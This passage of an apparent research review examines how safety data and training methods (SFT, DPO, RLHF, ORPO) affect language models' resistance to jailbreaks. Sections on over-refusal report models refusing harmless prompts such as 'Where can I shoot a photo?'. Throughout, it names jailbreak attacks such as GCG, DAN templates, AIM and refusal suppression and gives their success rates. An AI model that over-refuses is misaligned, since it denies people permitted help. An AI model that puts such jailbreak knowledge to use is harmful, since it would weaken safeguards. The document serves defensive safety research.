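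von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, searched public datasets for refusals and labelled more than 8,600 of them. Most came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large set of chatbot logs (4,894), followed by the instruction collection OpenOrca (1,315). They found 884 in ShareGPT and 120 in Alpaca, a popular instruction dataset. These are the refusals the search turned up, so they don't give the rate in each dataset. But even small numbers can matter. Bianchi and colleagues added as few as 100 safety examples to 20,000 from a cleaned version of Alpaca, and a few dozen stray refusals would be a large addition to 100.

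The search method is worth copying because it can find refusals that a keyword list would miss. It starts with a few known refusals and converts every response in the dataset to an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then takes the responses nearest to the known refusals, has a language model check them, adds the confirmed ones to the set of known refusals, and repeats.

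Someone then has to sort the results, because many refusals have nothing to do with safety. von Recum and colleagues separate "should not" refusals, such as those about privacy or illegal acts, from "cannot" refusals, such as a text model declining to draw a picture. Their 16 categories are hard to apply. Four people labelled the same 501 refusals and all agreed on a single category for only 27% of them, although the researchers had deliberately picked unusual examples. A count of safety refusals in general data should therefore include a range.

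Chat logs also contain harmful requests, which are easy to miss. Lambert and colleagues checked public datasets for overlap with their evaluations. They counted a test prompt as overlapping if more than half of its words were in eight-word sequences that also appeared in a training prompt. In one jailbreak test, 54% of the prompts overlapped with the part of WildChat they used, which contains real conversations with GPT-4, and 90% overlapped with LMSYS-Chat-1M. They removed the matching WildChat rows and didn't train on LMSYS-Chat-1M. A developer who skips this step trains the model on known jailbreaks, paired with whatever the chatbot replied, while recording the data as "general chat".

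Even RLVR training may include harmful requests. Half of the Tülu 3 RLVR prompts combine instructions from the Tülu 2 mix with a constraint that a program can check, such as a word count. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* found harmful requests in that mix. If any of these were sampled, the model was rewarded for meeting the constraint, whether it refused or complied.

### How much weight the safety data carries

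The influence of safety examples on training depends on their number, their length, and how the software averages the loss (the error that training reduces). Suppose an SFT mix has 600 safety examples with 60-token responses and 20,000 general examples with 300-token responses.

Share of examples: 600 / 20,600 = 2.9%

Share of tokens: (600 × 60) / (600 × 60 + 20,000 × 300) = 36,000 / 6,036,000 = 0.6%

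The safety data has 2.9% of the weight if every example counts equally, but 0.6% if every token does. Two developers could therefore train on this same file and give its refusals very different influence, depending on which weighting they use.

They might not even know it. Lambert and colleagues noticed that their SFT models did worse than models trained with other software, and traced the gap largely to this kind of averaging. Take a batch with one refusal of n₁ tokens and one general answer of n₂ tokens, with total losses l₁ and l₂. Processed together, they give

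(l₁ + l₂) / (n₁ + n₂),

which weights every token equally. To save memory, developers often process a batch in pieces and combine the results, a technique called gradient accumulation. If each piece holds one example and the software averages within pieces first, the loss becomes

(l₁/n₁ + l₂/n₂) / 2,

which weights every example equally. With 60 and 300 tokens, the refusal's share of the weight rises from one sixth to one half because of a memory setting. Lambert and colleagues avoided the problem by adding up the token losses without dividing, which weights all tokens equally. Chang and colleagues did the same.

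Neither share directly measures how much the safety data influences the model. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined a sample of the safety data from Bianchi and colleagues and found that most refusals open with a stock phrase and then give reasons. The refusal is largely determined by the end of the opening phrase, so a longer explanation adds tokens but little extra training on whether to refuse. An inventory should give both shares and state which kind of averaging the developer used.

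The count should also include repetition, by multiplying the number of distinct rows by the copies of each and by the passes over the data. For example, Tülu 3 includes ten copies of each of 24 hand-written prompts, and SFT passes over the data twice, so the model trains on each prompt 20 times.

The share of safety examples in published SFT experiments varies widely. Safety data made up between 0.5% and 9% of the mixes that Bianchi and colleagues tested, 12% of the prompts in Tülu 3, and 40% of the main mix in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*. A finding about SFT with safety data from one end of this range may not hold at the other.

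### What SFT, DPO and RLHF each take in

Every training algorithm has an objective, a formula that it minimizes or maximizes. In the formulas below, π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives response y to prompt x.

SFT takes a prompt and one response, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and minimises

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Σₜ is a sum over all the tokens in the response. Each term is small when the model gives a high probability to the next token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training on a refusal makes the model more likely to produce that refusal. Harmful answers become less likely only as a side effect, because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1.

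DPO takes a prompt with a chosen response, y_c, and a rejected one, y_r. It also needs a reference model, π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually the SFT checkpoint. Write Δ(y) for the change in a response's log-probability since then:

Δ(y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x).

DPO maximises

log σ(β × (Δ(y_c) − Δ(y_r))).

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The constant β sets how sensitive the formula is to a given change, and so how far the model tends to move from the reference. The formula rewards the model for making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

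The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the change in the refusal's log-probability and the change in the harmful answer's. Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the refusal by 5 and that of the harmful answer by 25. The difference is 20, so σ rises from 0.5 to σ(0.1 × 20) = 0.88. The DPO loss falls substantially even though the model has become less likely to give that refusal, whereas the SFT loss on the same refusal would rise.

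Each pair's influence on training is proportional to 1 − σ(β × (Δ(y_c) − Δ(y_r))), which is 0.5 at the start and 0.12 in the example above. Safety pairs that the model quickly learns to separate therefore soon contribute little, however many there are. Response length also matters, because a long harmful answer has more tokens whose probabilities can change than a short refusal. Lambert and colleagues used a version of DPO that divides each Δ by the length of its response.

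RLHF works in two steps. The first trains a reward model, R, on the same kind of pairs, by maximising

log σ(R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r)).

R(x, y) is the score that the reward model gives to a response, so this step teaches it to score chosen responses above rejected ones. In the second step, the language model generates its own responses to a set of prompts, and the training maximises the average of

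R(x, y) − β × Δ(y).

The first term rewards responses that score well. The second penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model, and its average over the model's own responses is the KL divergence. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

If the language model never produces a harmful answer to the training prompts in this second step, the reward model has none to penalise. If the language model produces a kind of harmful answer that was not in the reward model's training pairs, the result depends on how the reward model scores it.

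| Method | Learns directly from | Learns indirectly from |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Prompts and chosen responses | Nothing else |
| DPO | Prompts, chosen and rejected responses | Data from earlier stages, through the reference model |
| RLHF | Prompts and the model's own responses | Chosen and rejected responses, through the reward model; data from earlier stages, through the reference model |

When a developer runs DPO after SFT, the penalty for moving away from the reference model also protects the refusals the model learned during SFT. The comparison is then between SFT alone and SFT followed by an extra stage of training with DPO.

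### Four meanings of "the same data"

The loosest match gives both algorithms the same prompts. Lambert and colleagues did this when they compared DPO with PPO. They trained the reward model on a preference mix and reused the mix's prompts for PPO. Using the same prompts is often the closest match available for RLHF, because the model writes its own responses and they change as it learns, so no two runs will train on the same text.

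A closer match, which Meade and colleagues used for their two small models, keeps the prompts and chosen responses the same and gives the rejected responses only to DPO. This can still put SFT at a disadvantage, because a chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* suggests this is why SFT on existing public safety data, including HH-RLHF, gave mediocre results. Bianchi and colleagues also judged HH-RLHF unsuitable for SFT, because many of its replies to malicious questions are generic and don't properly refuse. Some of DPO's advantage on direct requests in Meade and colleagues' study could therefore come from a dataset that suits DPO better.

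*Olmo 3* gives an example from reasoning. Further SFT on responses from the larger Qwen3 model made the OLMo 3 model worse, but the same responses became useful when the developers paired them with worse ones and used DPO. The model could still learn from the contrast between the paired responses, which SFT doesn't use.

The third kind of match equalises the information by giving SFT the rejected responses too. Ordinary SFT can't use them, since it would learn to imitate them. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) includes a method that could, called conditional fine-tuning. It puts a "safe" or "unsafe" marker before each prompt and trains the model on responses of the matching kind, then uses the "safe" marker when the model is deployed. With this method, however, the comparison is no longer with plain SFT.

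Vennemeyer and colleagues matched the tasks, the number of training tokens and the optimisation settings when they compared six objectives. They describe the data as fixed, but they included unsafe responses among the rejected ones for DPO and for ORPO, a method that combines SFT with a preference term, and gave the SFT models no explicit safety signal. A difference between SFT and ORPO in that study could come from the objective, the unsafe responses or both.

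The fourth kind matches the amount of training. It has several versions that conflict, such as matching the number of examples and matching the number of tokens. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, each with a 60-token refusal and a 300-token harmful answer. One pass of SFT over the refusals covers 600,000 tokens, while one pass of DPO over the pairs covers 3.6 million, six times as many. If DPO also gets only 600,000 tokens, it sees about 1,667 pairs, a sixth of the dataset.

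Matching the number of updates (the steps that adjust the model's weights) has a similar problem, because the steps differ in size. The learning rate for the 8B Tülu 3 model was ten times higher in SFT than in DPO, and Chang and colleagues used a twelvefold difference. Using the same rate for both algorithms would probably leave at least one badly tuned. Matching compute would give RLHF far less training. In the test by Lambert and colleagues, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time on the same prompts.

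### Why the same pairs can be different data for different models

Preference data is on-policy if the responses come from the model in training, and off-policy if they come from other models. Lambert and colleagues found that including some on-policy data improved the results of DPO, so the same dataset can be better training data for one model than for another. Chang and colleagues trained all their models on preference pairs that the Allen Institute for AI had built with its own SFT model. The pairs were partly on-policy for that model but off-policy for all the others.

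The alternative is to keep the procedure the same and let each model generate its own pairs. But then the number of pairs depends on how safe the model already is. The procedure in *How I Aligned Your Model*, for example, yields a pair only if three sampled answers include both a refusal and an unsafe one. As a simplification, suppose each answer is unsafe with probability p and is otherwise a refusal, independently of the others. The chance of getting both kinds in three tries is

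1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p).

From 10,000 harmful prompts, a model that complies half the time would yield about 7,500 safety pairs (75%), while one that complies 5% of the time would yield about 1,400 (14%). The same procedure would therefore give the safer model far less safety data.

### Choosing a match

Each kind of match answers a different practical question.

| What is the same | What still differs | Question it answers |
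|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Responses, and any feedback on them | Which method does best on a given set of requests? |
| Prompts and chosen responses | Only DPO sees the rejected responses | Is it worth collecting rejected responses and using DPO? |
| Prompts, chosen and rejected responses | How each method uses them, and often the compute | Which method makes best use of a finished preference dataset? |
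| Updates, tokens or compute | How many examples each method sees | Which method does best on a fixed budget? |

The third match comes closest to separating the algorithm from the data, because the rejected responses are themselves safety data. A researcher who can only manage the second match should describe the result as the joint effect of DPO and the rejected responses. A third model would help to divide that effect. It would be trained with DPO on the same chosen refusals, but the rejected responses would also be refusals, only worse written. If it resisted jailbreaks as well as the model trained with harmful rejected responses, the harmful text would not explain the difference.

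## Changing the safety data while the algorithm stays fixed

Several experiments change only the safety data and keep the base model, algorithm and general data fixed. In the notation of the worked example, they estimate Y(SFT, without) − Y(SFT, with), or the same difference for DPO. The effects are large. A few hundred refusals can stop most harmful answers to direct requests. Resistance to adversarial prompts depends much more on the kind of training examples and how many kinds of attack they cover.

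### Adding a few hundred refusals

Bianchi and colleagues started from 2,000 questions that red-teamers had asked a chatbot to provoke harmful answers. They used GPT-3.5 to turn the questions into instructions and write safe responses, most of which were refusals. They then added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 general examples from Alpaca, and trained a copy of LLaMA-7B on each mix.

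Without any safety examples, the model gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Average harmfulness started to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8% of the training mix) were enough for a large reduction. Scores on general-ability tests hardly changed, and two other models, LLaMA-13B and Falcon-7B, showed similar patterns.

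The wording of the safety examples mattered as well as their number. Some models were trained on the original questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", and others on the same requests phrased as instructions to write a guide. The models trained on questions complied with malicious instructions more often than those trained on instructions. If turning a question into a command weakens the effect of safety training, a jailbreak that disguises the whole request should weaken it further.

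Bianchi and colleagues did not test their models on adversarial prompts, and they expected skilled attackers to succeed against them. Meade and colleagues trained a model called Saferpaca on Bianchi and colleagues' safety data, and the GCG attack quickly jailbroke it.

The figure of 500 to 1,000 examples is now mostly of historical interest because it comes from first-generation LLaMA models and a general dataset with few refusals. In the Tülu 3 SFT data, 500 examples would make up only 0.05% of the total, and the general data would already contain refusals.

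### Taking the refusals out of a full mix

Removing safety data from a complete training recipe tests the data's effect under more realistic conditions. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* did this with the Tulu 2 mix and the Llama 2 7B base model. On 159 direct requests from the HarmBench test set, the attack success rate (ASR) was 20.8% for the model trained on the original mix and 59.1% for the model trained on the mix without responses containing refusal phrases.

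The paper reports that about 300,000 rows remained but not how many the filter removed. The released Tulu 2 mix has about 326,000 rows, so the filter removed roughly 26,000, or 8%. Not all of these rows concerned safety, because the filter also matched stock phrases in which a chatbot says it has no personal views or experiences.

The effect varied widely by topic. The ASR for harassment and bullying rose from 0% to 71.4%, and for chemical and biological weapons and drugs from 7.1% to 54.8%. For misinformation it rose only from 53.7% to 68.5%, because the original mix had done little to prevent such answers. Refusals that end up in general data by accident can therefore cover some topics far more thoroughly than others.

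The refusals also gave much less protection against jailbreaks than against direct requests. On the paper's own set of 2,000 adversarial prompts, removing the refusals raised the ASR from 60.4% to 71.0%, an increase of 10.6 points, compared with 38.3 points for direct requests.

Lambert and colleagues ran a similar test on Tülu 3 by leaving out its safety datasets, which supply 11.8% of the SFT prompts. The average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while the model's other skills stayed nearly the same. This average combines tests of direct requests, adversarial prompts and over-refusal, so it doesn't show which results got worse.

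A score of 74.7 is high for a model with no dedicated safety data, partly because a model without safety training does well on tests of harmless requests. The hidden refusals in the general data probably also raise the score. If so, the drop of 18.4 points underestimates the effect of safety data as a whole.

### Direct examples do little against adversarial prompts

The best evidence on the type and amount of safety data comes from another experiment in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*. The researchers added between 2,000 and 60,000 safety examples from WildJailbreak to 150,000 rows of the filtered Tulu 2 mix. The added prompts were all direct in one series of models, all adversarial in another, and an equal mixture in a third. In every series, half of the added prompts were harmful ones with refusals and half were harmless look-alikes with helpful answers.

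The table gives the ASR on three tests. The second uses adversarial prompts built by the same method as the training examples, but from different harmful requests. The third uses Do-Anything-Now (DAN), a collection of human-written jailbreak templates.

| Safety examples added | Direct requests | Adversarial prompts built by the same method | DAN templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 72.5% | 74.7% |
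| 2,000 direct | 7.5% | 64.0% | 57.7% |
| 60,000 direct | 0.6% | 57.0% | 46.3% |
| 2,000 adversarial | 32.1% | 10.8% | 42.0% |
| 60,000 adversarial | 15.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| 2,000 mixed | 6.9% | 9.5% | 33.7% |
| 60,000 mixed | 2.5% | 2.3% | 14.3% |

The result for direct requests agrees with that of Bianchi and colleagues. Adding 2,000 direct examples, about 1,000 of them refusals, cut the attack success rate from 69.2% to 7.5%.

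In this experiment, the type of example mattered far more than the amount. The direct examples did little against adversarial prompts, and using thirty times as many lowered the ASR in the second test only from 64.0% to 57.0%. Using 2,000 adversarial examples instead of 2,000 direct ones lowered it to 10.8%.

Adversarial examples don't fully replace direct ones either. The model trained on 60,000 adversarial examples still answered 15.7% of direct requests, about twice as many as the model trained on 2,000 direct examples. This seems odd, since undisguised harmful requests should be easier to recognise. One possible reason is that the model saw refusals only after long, elaborate prompts and partly learned to associate refusing with such prompts.

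### How far a small fraction goes

The same figures allow a test of the claim that a small share of safety data does most of the work. The 2,000 mixed examples made up 1.3% of their training mix, and the 60,000 made up 29%. The share of the full reduction that the smaller set achieved was:

Direct requests: (69.2 − 6.9) / (69.2 − 2.5) = 93%

Adversarial prompts built by the same method: (72.5 − 9.5) / (72.5 − 2.3) = 90%

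DAN templates: (74.7 − 33.7) / (74.7 − 14.3) = 68%

The claim holds for direct requests and seems to hold for the adversarial prompts in the second test. But those prompts combine tricks from the same pool as the training prompts, so the model only had to handle new examples of familiar attacks. On the DAN templates, which come from a different source, the small set achieved about two-thirds of the reduction and left an ASR of 33.7%. Even those templates may not be entirely new to the model, because the researchers collected their tricks from real chatbot logs, where users may have tried similar templates.

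The remaining failures also matter more than the percentages suggest, because an attacker can try again. Suppose an attacker makes ten independent attempts, each with the average chance of success in the second test. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.095)¹⁰ = 63% with 2,000 mixed examples

1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁰ = 21% with 60,000.

Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one attack on a request is more likely to resist the next. But the calculation shows why a developer might want the other 58,000 examples even though they lower the ASR by only 7.2 points.

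The paper gives one figure per setting without an error range, and the figures don't always change steadily as examples are added. With mixed data, for example, the ASR in the second test was higher with 4,000 examples (11.1%) than with 2,000 (9.5%). Differences of a point or two therefore mean little. The researchers also didn't test these models against an optimised attack such as GCG, so the table applies only to jailbreaks written in ordinary language.

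### Why public preference data made poor SFT examples

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* tested three public safety datasets that predate WildJailbreak, adding each to the filtered Tulu 2 mix. Two were preference datasets, HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF, whose chosen responses the researchers used as SFT examples. The third consisted of DAN templates.

| Data added | Direct requests | WildJailbreak adversarial prompts | DAN templates |
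|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 45.3% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| Safe-RLHF | 77.4% | 69.0% | 69.3% |
| DAN | 53.5% | 68.3% | 27.3% |
| All three | 66.0% | 67.7% | 27.3% |
| WildJailbreak | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% |

The DAN data protected the model against DAN templates but did almost nothing against the WildJailbreak prompts. A developer who tested only on DAN templates would have concluded that the model had become much harder to jailbreak, when it had mainly learned to recognise one collection of attacks.

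Training on Safe-RLHF made the model less safe than training on no safety data. A chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one, so when both are harmful, SFT trains the model to reproduce a harmful answer. Such pairs may be common. In a 2026 study of PKU-SafeRLHF, a related dataset, only 5,406 of 63,094 pairs remained after filtering for prompts with one safe and one unsafe response.

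The weakness of HH-RLHF is its evasive replies. Bianchi and colleagues quote an exchange about the best time of day to steal from a shop, in which the assistant replies that it isn't familiar with stealing from shops. They also found that MPT-7B-Chat, whose training data included HH-RLHF, often answered malicious instructions by claiming not to understand them, as the dataset's responses do. Its average harmfulness score was 1.65, compared with 1.22 for their own model trained with 500 safety examples.

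Anthropic itself advises against training chatbots directly on HH-RLHF. DPO can still make use of an evasive reply when the rejected response is worse.

### More safety data in preference training

*Llama 2* reports an early experiment on a much larger scale. Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. As the amount of safety data grew, the models scored better on risky and adversarial prompts and the worst responses became rarer, while average helpfulness stayed constant.

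This experiment is also old, and it has two weaknesses as evidence about preference training. Meta scored the responses with its own safety reward model and didn't report an ASR. *Llama 2* also presents the experiment as part of RLHF but describes the training as two epochs of fine-tuning from the base model, which sounds more like SFT.

Later studies used DPO. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) applied it to four models that their developers had already trained for safety: Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B). Its dataset, Egida, expands 2,949 harmful requests with 20 styles of jailbreak. Each unsafe answer a model gave became the rejected response in a pair, with a safe answer from an unrelated model as the chosen one. This produced between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs per model.

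The researchers tested the models on topics and jailbreak styles that they had kept out of training. The attack success rate fell by 10 to 30 points. Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in Qwen 2.5 7B, which improved roughly in proportion to the amount of data. At cloud prices, the largest runs would have cost about $3 for the small models and $20 for the large ones.

The effect of the data depended heavily on the starting model. After training on 1,000 pairs, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found nothing in the developers' technical reports to explain this difference. A figure such as 2,000 pairs therefore can't be transferred from one model family to another.

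They also varied the number of topics from one to six and the number of jailbreak styles from one to 12. More variety helped in some cases, but not significantly, and the total number of pairs had a stronger effect. This doesn't necessarily contradict the large effect of data type in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, because that study compared jailbreaks with direct requests, while this one compared few jailbreak styles with many. The Egida models had also been through their developers' safety training, which may already have covered many kinds of attack. Variety could matter more for a model without earlier safety training.

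The judge was Llama-Guard-3-8B, which agreed with human raters on 78% of the responses they felt able to classify. The raters agreed with one another about as often.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) tested a wider range of dataset sizes. It ran DPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with between 100 and 63,094 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and measured the attack success rate under refusal suppression, a jailbreak that discourages the model from refusing. More pairs generally made the model more robust. Pairs with one clearly safe and one clearly unsafe response worked better than unfiltered pairs.

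The larger datasets also gave the model more training steps, because the researchers kept the number of passes over the data the same. Some of the benefit may therefore come from longer training. A researcher could test this by training on a small dataset for as many steps as the large one requires and checking whether the gap remains.

In their main experiment, Guan and colleagues trained three models on all 5,406 filtered pairs. The average ASR fell from 41.1% to 2.7% under AIM, a well-known jailbreak template, and from 28.8% to 1.7% under refusal suppression. Training on pairs from a single area, such as cybercrime, also improved safety in general. This fits the finding in the Egida experiments that the number of topics matters little.

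Training on PKU-SafeRLHF made the models far more resistant to two jailbreaks, even though the dataset isn't a collection of jailbreaks. In the SFT experiments, by contrast, direct examples gave little protection against adversarial prompts. DPO may carry over better from one kind of prompt to another. But the models trained with DPO had already had safety training, and the two jailbreaks are old, so the developers may have trained against them. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the studies differ in algorithm, starting model and attack.

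### The cost in refused harmless requests

Adding refusals to the training data can make a model reject harmless requests too. A model that Bianchi and colleagues trained with 2,000 safety examples responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?". They suspected that the training data contained too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In *Llama 2*, the rate of false refusals on 210 borderline prompts rose from 15% to 27% as Meta added safety data.

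*WILDTEAMING at Scale* tested the effect of look-alikes by leaving out parts of WildJailbreak. The full version used 50,000 examples of each type and about 300,000 general examples. The table gives the share of harmful prompts each model answered and the share of harmless prompts it refused.

| Safety examples added | Answered: direct harmful | Answered: adversarial harmful | Refused: direct harmless | Refused: adversarial harmless |
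|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| Direct, harmful only | 5.0% | 58.2% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Direct, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial, harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 54.8% |
| Adversarial, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| All harmful | 5.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |

A model trained only on harmful adversarial prompts refused 54.8% of harmless prompts written in the same style. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 1.0%, partly because it refused many prompts that looked like jailbreaks, whether or not they were harmful. Adding harmless adversarial prompts to the training data cut these false refusals to 2.8% and raised the ASR only to 2.5%.

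For direct prompts, leaving out the harmless examples caused much less over-refusal. The model trained on 50,000 direct harmful prompts refused 10.4% of harmless look-alikes, far below the rate that Bianchi and colleagues found with 2,000, so a lack of look-alikes can't fully explain their result. Their model trained on only 20,000 general examples, compared with about 300,000 here, and the extra ordinary helpful answers may have kept this model from refusing too often. The two studies also used different versions of the over-refusal test.

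Harmless examples sometimes lowered the ASR too. Adding them to the adversarial set cut the ASR from 44.3% to 16.0% on DAN templates and from 32.1% to 20.8% on direct requests. Training on harmful and harmless prompts in the same style may force a model to attend to the request itself. But the sets with harmless prompts were probably also larger, so the benefit could come partly from having more examples.

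Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found the opposite with DPO. Every mixture of Egida and general preference pairs produced a higher ASR than Egida alone, and they advise against mixing in safe data. Their general pairs weren't harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, though, so training on them couldn't teach a model to tell the two apart.

How much additional safety data increases over-refusal also depends on the model. Llama 3.1 70B was the safest model in the Egida experiments, but with close to 4,000 training pairs it refused more than 20% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate stayed stable with that many pairs, but with 50,000 it refused up to 35% of the prompts in the main set and 70% in the hard set. Qwen 2.5 72B showed no such increase even with 100,000 pairs. The researchers detected refusals by keyword, which can miscount an answer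 that begins with an apology and then helps.

### Harmless-looking data can weaken a model

Robustness also depends on training data that has no obvious connection with safety. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned their DPO models on 20,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, and the average ASR under AIM rose from 2.7% to 43.6%. The same fine-tuning raised the ASR of the models without the extra DPO from 41.1% to 73.5%, so it also damaged the developers' original safety training.

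In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) searched the Tülu 3 SFT data for the examples responsible for this kind of damage. They used each example's gradient, which describes how training on it would change the model's weights. Using a small model, they computed compressed gradients for all 939,343 examples and for 43,469 unsafe responses from PKU-SafeRLHF. They then removed the 20% of training examples whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe responses.

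The control was a dataset with a random 20% of the examples removed, because shrinking the dataset could change the results no matter which examples are missing. Each model was trained with three seeds and attacked with GCG.

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Selected 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 41.3% |
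| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 7.0% |

Selected removal beat random removal by 2.7 to 15.0 points across all four models. Compared with random removal, it also lowered the ASR by 2.7 to 6.0 points under ActorBreaker, an attack that approaches the harmful request gradually over several turns. The paper's headline 22% reduction is the relative fall from 47.7% to 37.0% for Qwen3.

Filtering the examples by content worked less well. The researchers used a language model to grade every example for safety and removed the worst 20%. For the three smaller models, the ASR under GCG stayed within about two points of the ASR after training on all the data, so the damaging examples don't seem to be the ones that look unsafe. The gradient method more often removed simple coding tasks and traces of failed program runs, but Reddy and colleagues stress that they haven't shown these features cause the damage.

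The gradient filter also removed 39% of the WildJailbreak examples and 41% of the WildGuardMix examples, the two main safety datasets in Tülu 3. The models became more robust after losing about 40,000 labelled safety examples. The over-refusal rate changed little and in no consistent direction, so the models hadn't simply become more cautious. Removing WildJailbreak examples could have made them refuse more attacks in that way, because many of those examples teach a model to answer prompts that look like jailbreaks. The removed WildJailbreak examples were 21% shorter on average, and some were bare refusals, which may teach a model less than refusals that offer an alternative.

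For Llama 3.2 1B, the researchers varied the share of data they removed:

| Share removed | ASR under GCG |
|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 39.0% |

The damage seems to be spread over a large part of the dataset rather than concentrated in a few examples. Removing the worst 5% brought only 3.0 points of the 7.7-point benefit, a difference small enough to be partly chance. Removing 40% cancelled the benefit, probably because the filter had started to remove examples that supported safety.

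A small set of examples can greatly weaken a model's safety when the model trains on nothing else. Reddy and colleagues cite an experiment by He, Xia and Henderson, who fine-tuned a model on 100 ordinary examples selected by their gradients. The attack success rate rose above 70%, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. The same 100 examples would have far less influence in a mix of 939,343 examples.

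## Changing the algorithm while the data stays fixed

To isolate the algorithm's effect, a researcher has to estimate Y(SFT, with) − Y(DPO, with), or the same difference for another preference method. Four studies come close. The reported differences range from less than 2 points to more than 40, and the largest come from comparisons in which the safety data changed too. Preference training usually does better than SFT, but the best preference method differs between studies.

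### SFT and ORPO from the same base models

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained one copy of each of three base models with ordinary SFT, another with SFT on responses that also reasoned about whether the request was safe, and a third with ORPO, whose loss adds a preference term to the SFT loss. Starting from base models kept the developers' own safety training out of the comparison.

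The table shows the ASR on 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak and on 420 prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark, a mix of direct requests and six kinds of jailbreak. The last column shows the share of 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that each model refused.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
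| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

On WildJailbreak, the ORPO models' attack success rates were 16.5 to 40.8 percentage points lower than those of the SFT models. The 95% intervals extend about 2 points either side of each figure, so the choice of test prompts can't explain the gap. A general tendency to refuse more can't explain it either, because the ORPO models refused fewer harmless prompts.

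The SFT and ORPO models trained on different data, although the paper describes the comparison as holding the base model, training data and hyperparameters (the settings of the training run) fixed. The SFT models trained on 16,000 harmless examples from Alpaca and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a collection of responses labelled for safety. ORPO needs pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so the researchers matched the 4,000 BeaverTails prompts back to the original dataset and obtained 11,179 training examples. As described, this set contains no Alpaca examples. ORPO therefore trained on nearly three times as many BeaverTails examples as SFT, with no general data mixed in, and also had the rejected responses.

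The amount of training also differed, since three passes over the data at 128 examples per update came to about 470 updates for SFT and about 260 for ORPO. The missing general data may have made the ORPO models less capable. On a 200-question knowledge test, the Llama model scored 28.5% after ORPO and 35.5% after SFT, while random guessing would score 25%. A less capable model may give fewer harmful answers because it gives fewer useful answers of any kind.

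ORPO roughly halved over-refusal in Llama and Qwen. This is hard to explain by the data alone, because training without 16,000 harmless requests should make a model more likely to refuse harmless prompts. The contrast between safe and unsafe responses may have helped these models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Running SFT on the chosen responses from the same 11,179 pairs would test this.

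The models trained with reasoning show the effect of adding new text while keeping the algorithm the same. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, so these models were trained on safety material that the ordinary SFT models did not have. Adding the reasoning cut Llama's ASR by 27.6 points on StrongREJECT, compared with 33.1 for ORPO. On WildJailbreak, the reduction was only 2.5 points, and the intervals for the two SFT models overlap. A researcher who tested only on StrongREJECT would have concluded that better SFT data could provide most of the benefit of ORPO.

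The intervals don't account for variation between training runs. Even two test runs of the same Gemma ORPO checkpoint gave different results on 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%), so the 4.4-point difference in over-refusal between Gemma's SFT and ORPO models is weak evidence that the algorithms differ.

### Preference methods trained on the same pairs

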